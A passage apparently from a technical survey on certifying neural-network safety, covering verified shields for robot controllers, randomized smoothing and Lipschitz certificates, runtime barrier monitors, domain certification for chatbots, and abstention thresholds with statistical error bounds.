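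ε-ProVe gives a statistical bound rather than a proof. It applies the clean-test bound from the previous section to each box, using points sampled uniformly from that box. A box labeled "safe" may still contain unsafe inputs, and a system in use could encounter them much more often than their share of the box's volume suggests.

Stronger guarantees require more computation. Björklund and colleagues use straight-line bounds to find regions in which every input satisfies the property. Their improvements made the method at least ten times faster on control problems and extended it to some image networks, where it covers changes to a patch of the image. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead computes upper and lower limits on the probability of an unsafe output. In its ACAS Xu tests, a branch-and-bound method used for comparison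 timed out on every problem.

### Running a shield only where the network might fail

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) use such a map to decide when a robot needs protection. They trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The five best agents on the simpler task had no collisions in 100 random trials, but formal verification found inputs on which each of them would behave unsafely. In other runs, the same agents had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. These rates are consistent with the earlier trials, since 100 trials without a collision only rule out rates above about 3%.

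A *shield* is a separate component that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that would break a safety rule. With a shield, the five agents had no collisions. But running the shield at every step made the system 31 to 40 times slower, even though it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

To save this time, Corsi and colleagues switch the shield off wherever they have proved that the agent's own choice is safe. They first use ε-ProVe to propose safe boxes. Marabou, an exact verifier, then rechecks each box, and any box with a counterexample goes on the unsafe list. This recheck replaces the statistical bound with a proof and takes roughly two hours of computing per agent before deployment.

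The unsafe list had about 60,000 boxes on average, and searching it at every step would use up much of the time saved. Corsi and colleagues therefore merge the boxes into fewer, larger ones. A merged box may include some safe inputs, for which the shield runs unnecessarily, but the list still covers every unsafe input it covered before.

With this method, the shield was active for 29% to 45% of steps in the simpler task, and the system ran 13 to 22 times slower than without a shield. In the other task, where a robot finds its way without a map, the shield's active share ranged from 1.3% of steps with one agent to 62% with another. Corsi and colleagues skipped the exact recheck for this task to save time, so the guarantee there is only statistical.

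The shield depends on a correct description of the safety rules and of how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions. The shield's replacement actions follow the rules but may be poor choices for the task.

### A small verified module in a large robot controller

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movements. These models are far too large for today's verifiers. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) get around this in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* with a design called FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), which keeps the large model but gives a small network the final choice of action.

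The large *controller* condenses the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1, called the context. The *safety module*, the only part that is verified, is a network with two layers of 32 neurons. It takes the context and a few readings from safety sensors, such as distances from a laser scanner, and outputs the action.

The safety properties refer only to the sensor readings. For example, if the three leftmost of eleven laser readings are all 20 cm or less, the robot must not turn left or drive forward. Each property must hold for every possible context, so the result stands even if the controller misreads the scene completely. The verifier has to cover all of these contexts but can only search a finite box, so the context needs fixed limits.

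Corsi and colleagues use ε-ProVe to find the region of the safety module's input space where all the properties hold. They call the fraction of the space this region covers the *certified volume*. Outside this region, a shield checks the module's action and replaces it if it is unsafe. They tested the design in simulation, in a simple two-dimensional playground, in indoor navigation with a wheeled robot, and in outdoor navigation with a four-legged robot. The indoor robot had two versions, one with a custom controller and one built on SmolVLA, an existing vision-language-action model.

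| Task | Certified volume | Success without → with shield | Violations without → with shield | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

Verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes, and the shield removed every observed violation. The playground result provides little evidence about the shield's effect, because that robot had no violations without the shield either.

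The shield lowered success rates only slightly, except in the SmolVLA version, where the rate fell by almost 12 percentage points even though the shield changed only about one action in 90. An indoor episode can last 500 steps, so a full-length episode would have five or six changed actions. A few changes may be enough to push a robot off its route or leave it stuck, but the published averages don't show whether this happened.

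Corsi and colleagues also tested the design, without retraining, on a real wheeled robot in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. With the shield, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 episodes (61.1%) and never collided. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of episodes, which would be 5 of 18. The difference is probably real, but 18 episodes without a collision only rule out collision rates above about 15%.

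The certificate for this robot is also weaker than those for the simulations. Corsi and colleagues used 100 sample points per box instead of 3,500 to keep the computation manageable. They state a target of at most 0.5% unsafe volume with 97.6% confidence. Under the original ε-ProVe formula, however, 100 sample points that all test safe give that confidence only that the unsafe volume is at most about 3.7%, and only for one box at a time.

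Separating the sensors seems to have helped. In one failure, the tracking system reported the wrong position and the robot lost its way, but it still avoided obstacles because the shield relied only on the laser scanner.

However, safety now depends on the scanner being right. When a laser beam returns no valid reading, the software records the maximum distance of 3 metres, so an obstacle that returns no signal looks like open space. Read literally, the rule for the left side also applies only if all three readings are short, so a narrow object detected by only one beam would not trigger it. The verification results hold for the readings that reach the safety module and for the rules as written. Engineers need other evidence that the readings match the room and that the rules cover the obstacles in it.

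### Certified volume and the states a robot visits

The two indoor versions follow the same safety rules, but the one with the larger certified volume had about nine times as many overridden actions. Certified volume weights every part of the input space equally, but a robot in use spends most of its time in a small part of that space.

Corsi and colleagues relate the two in a bound:

share of steps in the uncertified region ≤ d̄ × uncertified volume.

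Here d̄ is the highest density of visits anywhere in the space, relative to visits spread evenly. If a robot visited every part equally often, d̄ would be 1, and with 9% of its space uncertified it would spend 9% of its time there. But a robot with only 1% of its space uncertified might spend 40% of its time in that part, for example if its work keeps it close to walls. The density of visits there would average 40, so d̄ would be at least 40, and certifying 99% of the space would give very little reassurance.

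High values of d̄ are likely when there are many inputs. Neighbouring laser beams usually hit the same wall and give similar readings, but most of the input volume consists of combinations in which the readings vary wildly, which a robot will rarely or never meet. A large certified volume could therefore consist mostly of impossible situations, and a large uncertified volume could be harmless for the same reason.

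A similar bound limits how much the shield can reduce the robot's total reward. The loss is at most the number of steps, times d̄, times the uncertified volume, times the highest possible reward for an episode. For the SmolVLA version, with 500 steps and 8.8% uncertified, the bound is at least 44 times the highest possible reward, which is too high to be informative about the actual loss. The bound shows that shrinking the uncertified region lowers the worst case, but it can't predict how well a particular robot will perform.

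The same problem affects the small unsafe fraction that ε-ProVe may leave inside certified boxes. That fraction could be 0.5% of the volume but a larger share of what the robot encounters. Rechecking each box with an exact verifier, as in the 2024 shielding work, would remove this uncertainty.

The share of visited states that fall inside the certified region is the more useful figure for deployment. Engineers can estimate it from operating logs by weighting each box by its expected use, as in the reliability formula of the previous section. They need to update the weights when the robot moves to a new building. On the real robot, 22.9% of the volume was uncertified and the shield intervened in 7.8% of steps, but both figures could differ in another room.

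### What stays beyond proof

FEARL works for collisions and boundaries because a few distances or coordinates are enough to decide whether an action is safe. Corsi and colleagues give a counterexample in which a household robot should not put a glass cup near the edge of a table. To follow this rule, the robot has to recognise the cup and the edge in an image, and nobody knows how to describe all such images as limits on pixel values. Nobody knows how to write such limits for whether the robot understood its instructions either, so a robot with a perfect safety certificate may still go to the wrong place.

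The large network as a whole also remains unverified. The SmolVLA version uses a model with about 256 million parameters, and FEARL limits only what that model can make the robot do. It guarantees nothing about the model's perception or planning. This approach needs a small component that can check an action using a few numbers. Such a component could perhaps stop a language model from making a payment above a fixed amount, but it could not stop the model from misleading a patient.

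The number of boxes also multiplies with the number of inputs, as the number of cells does in the previous section. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and splitting each value into only two ranges gives a number of boxes that is 925 digits long. Engineers cannot map all these boxes beforehand, but they can still try to prove something about the small neighbourhood of each picture as it arrives.

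## Computing a certificate for each input as it arrives

Engineers can compute a certificate for each input as it arrives, instead of mapping safe boxes in advance. For a classifier, the certificate usually guarantees that the label stays the same for every input within a certain distance, called the radius. This rules out *adversarial examples* within that radius, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the label. If the system can't compute a certificate, it can abstain and use its fallback.

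A verifier can check a small box around each picture, but this is usually too slow during operation. Faster methods change the classifier itself to make certificates easier to compute. Most of them measure distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with values from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 could mean changing one value from black to white, or 1,000 values by about 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

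### Voting on noisy copies

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the largest radius that such a vote can guarantee. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Classify the copies and note the most common label.
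2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the label. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If p is above 0.5, return the label with the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If the noise level is 0.5 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. Raising p to 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16, and lowering it to 0.6 gives 0.13. The radius falls to zero at p = 0.5, so the procedure abstains when p is 0.5 or less.

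The guarantee works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much. If someone moves the image by a distance d, the winning label's share can fall no lower than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. In the example, a move of 0.3 could reduce the share from 90% to 75%. A move of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, where another label could win. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so the method works for networks of any size.

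Computing a certificate this way is slow. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per photograph on a graphics card of the time. A quicker version, which returns the label without a radius, took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies. It abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention much more common by finding a small change to the input that splits the vote almost evenly. The system then rarely gives a wrong label, but the fallback has to handle the extra inputs.

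More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. In the 2019 tests, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of ImageNet photographs correctly at a noise level of 0.25 and 44% at a level of 1. Later work therefore removes the noise before classifying each copy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. Such a model can estimate the amount of noise incorrectly, and the classifier then receives images unlike its training data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle these errors and reports record certified accuracy on three benchmarks.

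### Networks with a "not certifiable" output

A certificate can also come from a limit on how quickly a network's scores change. The *Lipschitz constant* of a score is the most it can change per unit of distance moved by the input. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, use this limit to add an extra output, ⊥, which means "not certifiable". Suppose the network gives its highest score, yⱼ, to label j, and the certificate should hold up to a distance ε. The score of the extra output is

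y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε over all other labels i,

where Kᵢ and Kⱼ are upper limits on the Lipschitz constants of the two scores. Within the distance ε, the winner can lose at most Kⱼε and a rival can gain at most Kᵢε. If yⱼ is still above y⊥, no rival can overtake it.

For example, suppose "cat" scores 5, "dog" scores 3, both constants are 1, and ε is 0.5. Then y⊥ is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, so the network answers "cat" with a certificate. If "dog" scored 4.2 instead, y⊥ would be 5.2 and the network would abstain.

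Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a limit for the whole network, but in ordinary networks it is far too large to be useful. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories, it was over ten million. Leino and colleagues therefore train the network with the extra "not certifiable" output included. That output is never the correct answer in training, so the network learns to give correct labels by a large enough margin to certify them. This brought the limit down to about 16.

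The limit stays fixed after training, so computing a certificate takes little more computation than running the network once. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 0.4 seconds, compared with about ten hours for randomized smoothing.

These certificates are valid only if the limit is a true upper bound. A common way of computing it approaches the right value from below, so stopping too early makes the radius too large. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) report that other researchers formally checked the original software of Leino and colleagues and found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of test images of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that distance.

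### How much current networks can certify

Researchers usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives these results for networks with certificates based on Lipschitz limits.

| Benchmark | Radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
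| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These results improve considerably on those of Leino and colleagues, who reached 58.4% on CIFAR-10 at the smallest radius. Some of the gain comes from training on extra generated images. Without them, the best result of Hu and colleagues at that radius was 73.2%. The ImageNet networks have 2 billion parameters, so this kind of certification no longer requires a small network.

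The radii are still tiny. A distance of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about two thirds of one brightness step. Certification also lowers accuracy. The ImageNet network trained for a radius of 1 labels only 41% of photographs correctly. Randomized smoothing had already certified 37% at that radius in 2019, but its guarantee allows a small chance of error, and the test used only 500 photographs.

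### Certified answers can be wrong

A certificate shows that an answer is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong about a picture, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong for every nearby picture.

Certified answers are often wrong on harder benchmarks. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained a network with a "not certifiable" output on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The network certified its answers for 36.0% of test images, but only 28.1% were both certified and correct. The other 7.9% had certificates for wrong labels, so about 22% of the certified answers were wrong. Without abstention, 53% of the network's answers were wrong, so certified answers were more likely to be correct in this test, but far from guaranteed to be.

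A certificate also doesn't show that an input resembles the training data. A network can give one label a large lead on a picture unlike anything it was trained on, and the method will still certify that label. Even everyday changes to an image can fall far outside the certified radius. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by adding 10 to every value, on a scale of 0 to 255, moves it a distance of about 2.2, 15 times the smallest radius in the table.

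### Some classes get fewer certificates

Certified accuracy is an average, so it can hide kinds of input on which a network does worse. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images with ten land-use labels, Leino and Fredrikson's standard network abstained on about 20% of all test images but 39% of those labelled "highway".

The labels cause much of this difficulty. A highway image may show a road through a field or across a river, but the benchmark accepts only one label. The network gives two labels similar scores, so the top label's lead is too small for a certificate.

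Leino and Fredrikson therefore relax the guarantee and let the network certify a set of labels. In one version, the network looks for a set of up to three top-scoring labels such that no small change can alter which labels are in the set. If it certifies "highway or annual crop", for example, a small change could swap the order of those two but could not bring in "forest". This version cut abstentions on EuroSAT from 20.4% to 7.3% and certified 72% of the highway images on which the standard network had abstained.

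A second version lets designers choose which labels the network may group together. Abstentions fell to 17.0% when any label could share a set with "highway" and "river", and to 15.1% when the two kinds of cropland could also share a set. In both versions, an attacker may still be able to choose which label in the set comes first. Designers therefore need to decide whether confusing those labels would matter in their application, because the relaxed certificate would hide that confusion without preventing it.

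### Rechecking a controller during operation

For a controller, the more useful guarantee is that the system will stay safe over the next few seconds. Engineers can prove long-term safety with a *barrier function*, which assigns a number to every state of the system. The number must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and the controller must never let it fall below zero. If these conditions hold, the system can't reach an unsafe state. The function is often a neural network itself, and proving them over the whole state space may take too long.

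In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check the conditions only where the system might soon go. At each step, their monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time, given the limits on its controls. If the region contains an unsafe state, the monitor checks the barrier function along the part of the safety boundary within reach, and triggers the fallback if the check fails.

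In the simulations, one satellite approached another, with a new control decision every 100 milliseconds. For one barrier network, an attempt at a full proof in advance had not finished after two hours. The monitor took under 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when looking 20 seconds ahead. It found violations of the barrier conditions in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when looking 20 seconds ahead. A violation means the proof of safety fails somewhere the satellite could reach, so many of these runs might have ended safely anyway.

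The method's guarantee requires every check to finish before the next observation, which an average check time can't establish. Checks take longest near the safety boundary, where the monitor may have many pieces to examine. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that a system already close to the boundary may not have time for its fallback to work.

### Keeping a language model on topic

Image certificates are hard to extend to language models. Most language models use *attention*, which weighs the parts of a text against one another, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified an attention-based model at radii comparable to those for other image networks. A guarantee for small changes would also be of limited use, because someone trying to misuse a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt.

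In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) limit how likely a chatbot is to give a particular off-topic reply, whatever the prompt. They call this *domain certification*. Their algorithm, VALID, pairs the large model with a small *guide model* trained only on text about the permitted subject.

The large model drafts a reply y to a prompt x. The guide then computes G(y), the probability that it would have produced the same text, without seeing the prompt. VALID accepts the draft if

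L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where L(y|x) is the large model's probability of writing the reply, N is the reply's length in tokens, and k is a threshold that the designer chooses. If the draft fails, the large model tries again, up to T times in total, and then the system abstains.

A draft that fails the test can never reach the user. If a draft passes, the large model's chance of writing it in any one attempt was at most 2^(kN) × G(y). With T attempts, the chance that the system gives this reply is therefore at most

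2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The prompt does not appear in this bound, so it holds for every possible prompt, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Suppose k is 3, T is 5 and the reply has 20 tokens. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01, the bound is 2⁶⁰ × 5 × 0.01²⁰, or about 2⁻⁷¹. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.5, the bound is about 2⁴², which restricts nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. With these settings, the bound restricts only replies whose tokens have a geometric mean probability below about 0.115 under the guide.

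The bound applies to each off-topic reply separately. The chance of getting any off-topic reply is the sum of the chances of each one, and there are far too many to list. If 10²² of them, a tiny fraction of all possible 20-token texts, each had a bound of 2⁻⁷¹, the bounds would add up to more than 1. Emde and colleagues therefore report the largest single bound over a finite test set of off-topic replies.

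In the paper's example, a service handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic reply from the test set per year, and the suggested limit on the probability of each reply is about 10⁻⁹. It can be easy to miss that this limit applies to each reply separately. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so it would give any particular reply at most about 0.3 times a year on average. But if the test set had 1,000 replies at this limit, the bounds would allow about 300 off-topic replies a year.

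Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. With k set to reject 10% of on-topic samples, 95% of off-topic samples had bounds below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three tests. The medical system paired a large model of 8 billion parameters with a guide of 184 million. The large model alone scored 73.4% on a benchmark of medical questions. The score fell to 66.7% when every off-topic test reply needed a bound of at most 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰, because VALID also rejected more good answers.

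The guide doesn't receive the prompt, which makes it resistant to attack but also causes mistakes. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that may correctly reply "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due. The guide might accept the same reply to a question about how often to shower. They suggest training the large model to repeat the subject of the question, so that the word "shower" would appear in the reply the guide checks. The guide may also fail to distinguish two similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a medical chatbot could stay on topic while giving dangerous advice.

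## Setting an abstention threshold with a bound on error

A certificate can show that an answer is stable or on topic, but the answer may still be wrong. Engineers can limit wrong answers more directly with *selective prediction*, in which the system gives each answer a confidence score and abstains if the score is below a threshold. The system's *coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, and its *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers.

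A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) reports such curves for image networks, using the network's highest output probability as the score. At a lenient threshold, one network answered 96% of ImageNet test photographs and got 25% of them wrong. Stricter thresholds cut the error rate to 10% at 65% coverage and to 1.6% at 26% coverage.

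### Weighing mistakes against abstentions

The best point on the curve depends on how bad a mistake is compared with an abstention. Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), settles this when both costs are known. Suppose a wrong answer costs €50 and passing the question to a person costs €10. If an answer has a probability r of being wrong, giving it costs 50r euros on average, so the system should abstain when r is above 10/50, or 20%. In general, it should abstain when

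probability of error > cost of abstaining / cost of a mistake.

The system doesn't need an exact value for r. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when the ratio is 0.2, the decision depends only on whether the probability of being right is above 80%. Probabilities of 88% and 96% therefore lead to the same decision.

Sometimes nobody can measure the harm of an error and the harm of abstaining in the same units. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving system that can hand control back to the driver. In such cases, engineers can set a target for selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which accepts inputs whose probability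 of error is no higher than some cutoff.

The cutoff for an answer's chance of error is usually higher than the target. If many answers are almost certainly right, a system with a 5% target can also give some that have, say, a 10% chance of being wrong. Selective risk is an average, so a 5% target does not limit each answer's risk to 5%.

All of this assumes that the system knows the true probability of error, but real systems only have a score that approximates it. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and separate thresholds for different classes can do better. A score of 0.9 may not mean 90% accuracy, so engineers also need to measure how often answers above a threshold are wrong.

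### Measuring errors on a calibration set

The measurement uses a *calibration set*, a collection of labelled examples that the model was not trained on. They must come from the same source as the inputs the system will meet. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method and a more recent one for language models, by Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, share the same basic steps:

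1. Run the model on the calibration set, and record each answer's score and whether the answer is right.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the answers that the system would give and the errors among them.
3. Use these two counts to compute an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. Keep the threshold with the most coverage whose bound meets the target. If no threshold meets it, report that the target is out of reach.

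For k errors in n answers, the exact 95% upper bound is the error rate p at which the probability of seeing k or fewer errors would be 5%:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. With no errors, this reduces to the bound for clean tests given earlier. With 12 errors in 400 answers, it gives 4.8%, just under a 5% target.

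In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 calibration questions, a target of 5%, and five candidate thresholds.

| Threshold | Answers given | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| 0.85 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| 0.80 | 500 | 22 | 4.4% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
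| 0.70 | 600 | 39 | 6.5% | 8.4% | 9.2% |

The 95% bounds support a threshold of 0.85, at which the system answers 40% of the questions. The observed error rate alone would lead the developer to choose 0.80 and answer half the questions, but the true error rate at that threshold could plausibly be above 6%.

The choice of formula matters too. Dong and Shinnou also tried a simpler bound, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of answers and δ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong. For 12 errors in 400 answers and a δ of 5%, it gives 9.1%, almost twice the exact bound. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, they randomly split the data into calibration and test halves 100 times. With a 5% target, the simpler bound never gave an acceptable threshold for six of the seven language models, while the exact bound gave one in every split for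 four of the seven.

### Trying several thresholds

Any 95% bound can be wrong, so a developer who tries many thresholds is more likely to accept a bad one by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the formula for independent tests. If five bad thresholds were tested independently, the chance of accepting at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The real chance is lower because the thresholds are tested on many of the same answers, but it can still be above 5%.

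The simplest correction is the one used for cells, which here requires a 99% bound for each of the five thresholds. The bound for 12 errors in 400 answers then rises to 5.6%, which is above the target, so the developer has to use a threshold of 0.90 and coverage drops to 30%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv keep this penalty small with a binary search. They sort the calibration examples by score, test a threshold in the middle, and repeatedly halve the remaining range, which takes only 15 tests for 25,000 examples. In one experiment, they counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. Their method guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence, and the network answered 59% of the test photographs with an error rate of 1.9%. When only the best guess counted, the network answered 26% of the photographs at the same target.

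Testing in a fixed order avoids the penalty. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to abstention. The developer lists the thresholds before looking at the calibration results, usually from strictest to most lenient, then tests each one at the full 95% confidence level and stops at the first failure. In the table, the first three thresholds pass and the fourth fails, so the system can use 0.85 and keep its 40% coverage.

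This works because the developer can't accept any threshold with a true error rate above 5% without accepting the earliest such threshold in the list, and the chance of accepting that one is at most 5%. The argument fails if the developer chooses the order after seeing the results or continues past a failure.

The first threshold on the list also has to let through enough answers. For a 5% error target at 95% confidence, it needs at least 59. With fewer, the test would fail even if every answer were correct, and testing would stop immediately.

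Dong and Shinnou's published algorithm doesn't meet these conditions. Their proof corrects for the number of thresholds, but the algorithm omits this correction on the grounds that it tests thresholds in a fixed order. However, it tries every score in the calibration set and continues after failures, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm as printed.

The algorithm still did fairly well in tests. With the exact bound and a 5% target on TriviaQA, six of the seven models had average error rates between 3.7% and 4.2%, with coverage between 24% and 72%. For the seventh, Vicuna-7B, the algorithm found an acceptable threshold in only one of the 100 divisions, and the error rate on that division's test half was 5.7%. On a set of common-sense questions, it found an acceptable threshold for Vicuna-13B in 14 divisions, with an average error rate of 5.5%.

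If a model rarely passes, its few passes are likely to be due to luck. Even with a proper correction, the guarantee only limits how often the procedure returns a bad threshold across all runs, and runs that find no threshold count as successes. A large share of the thresholds it does return could therefore be bad.

The bound also depends on how the developer defines an error. For TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if software scored its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or higher. A wrong answer that scored that high would not count towards the error rate.

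### Conformal abstention

*Conformal abstention* starts from coverage instead of error. It adapts conformal prediction, which usually returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. This is hard to apply to free text because a right answer can be worded in countless ways. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model give a single answer or abstain.

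They rank the answers to n calibration questions by uncertainty and set the threshold so that a share 1 − α of them passes. If the next question comes from the same source, the probability that the system answers it is between

1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

This guarantee needs no labels because it is only about how often the system answers. It holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so coverage with any one set may be somewhat higher or lower.

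A second formula uses labels to bound how often the answers are right. Suppose the model gets c of the n calibration questions right, and a new right answer has at least a probability 1 − β of passing the threshold. Then Bayes' rule gives

P(right, if answered) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n.

For the third row of the table, the formula gives an upper bound of about 3.2% on the error rate, barely above the observed 3% and well below the exact bound of 4.8%. The bound is this low because the formula treats c/n, the accuracy on the calibration set, as the model's true accuracy. This leaves almost no margin for the possibility that the model happened to do unusually well on the calibration set, so the result is better treated as an estimate. A developer who needs a guarantee on errors can apply the exact bound to the same threshold, provided the coverage target was fixed in advance.

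Xu and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier method that limits the probability that the system both answers and is wrong. In the third row, the system answers 12 of the 1,000 questions wrongly, or 1.2%, although 3% of its answers are wrong. A system that answers only 10% of questions could get half of its answers wrong and still meet a 5% limit on this probability.

### Confidence scores for language models

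The exact bound holds for any score, even a random one. But with a random score, abstaining more often would not lower the error rate among answered questions. A useful score ranks wrong answers below right ones. Researchers often measure this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for a random score and 1 for a perfect one.

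*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) compares uncertainty scores on 12 open models that answer questions about images. The table gives each score's AUROC for three answer lengths, its average coverage at a 20% error rate, and the compute it needs relative to generating one answer.

| Score | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers | Coverage | Cost |
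|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 28% | 1× |
| Self-evaluation | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 45% | 2× |
| Token uncertainty | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 36% | 2× |
| Agreement between samples | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 46% | 11× |

Stated confidence is a number the model writes beside its answer. For self-evaluation, the model is shown its answer and judges whether it is true, and the score is the probability it gives to "true". Token uncertainty measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens at the least certain point in the answer. For agreement, the model answers ten more times, and software compares the meanings of these answers.

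On short answers, token uncertainty works almost as well as agreement and takes far less compute. On long answers, it is little better than chance, because correctness depends less on any single token. Token uncertainty also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Seifi and colleagues generated answers at a low temperature, which concentrates nearly all the probability on one token. At that temperature, token uncertainty had an AUROC of only 0.62 on short answers. A second pass at a higher temperature raised this to 0.75.

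Self-evaluation improves as models get larger. On long answers, it beat agreement in models with 26 to 72 billion parameters, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.72. Choosing between token uncertainty and self-evaluation based on answer length gave 48% coverage, slightly more than any single score. This took twice as much compute as generating one answer.

The models answered 61% of questions correctly on average. With a score that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, a model this accurate could answer about 76% of questions with an error rate of 20% on those it answered, because 0.61/0.76 is about 0.80. The available scores perform much worse, and few safety-critical uses could tolerate a 20% error rate.

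If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its samples agree perfectly, and no threshold on agreement can separate that answer from a right one. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "confidently wrong" regime. On biomedical questions, agreement scores could not bring the Ministral 8B model's error rate down to 15% without making it abstain on nearly all of them.

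Phillips and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal representation of the question whether its answer will be right. On TriviaQA, agreement had a higher AUROC than the probe for Llama 3.2 3B (0.88 against 0.81) but a lower one for Qwen3 4B (0.84 against 0.89). The two scores were only moderately correlated, and combining them generally gave better results than agreement alone. The main exception was the hardest set of medical questions, where adding the probe did not reliably help the system meet its target error rate. A probe needs labelled examples for training, separate from the calibration set. Phillips and colleagues tested only small models and short answers, so larger models may behave differently.

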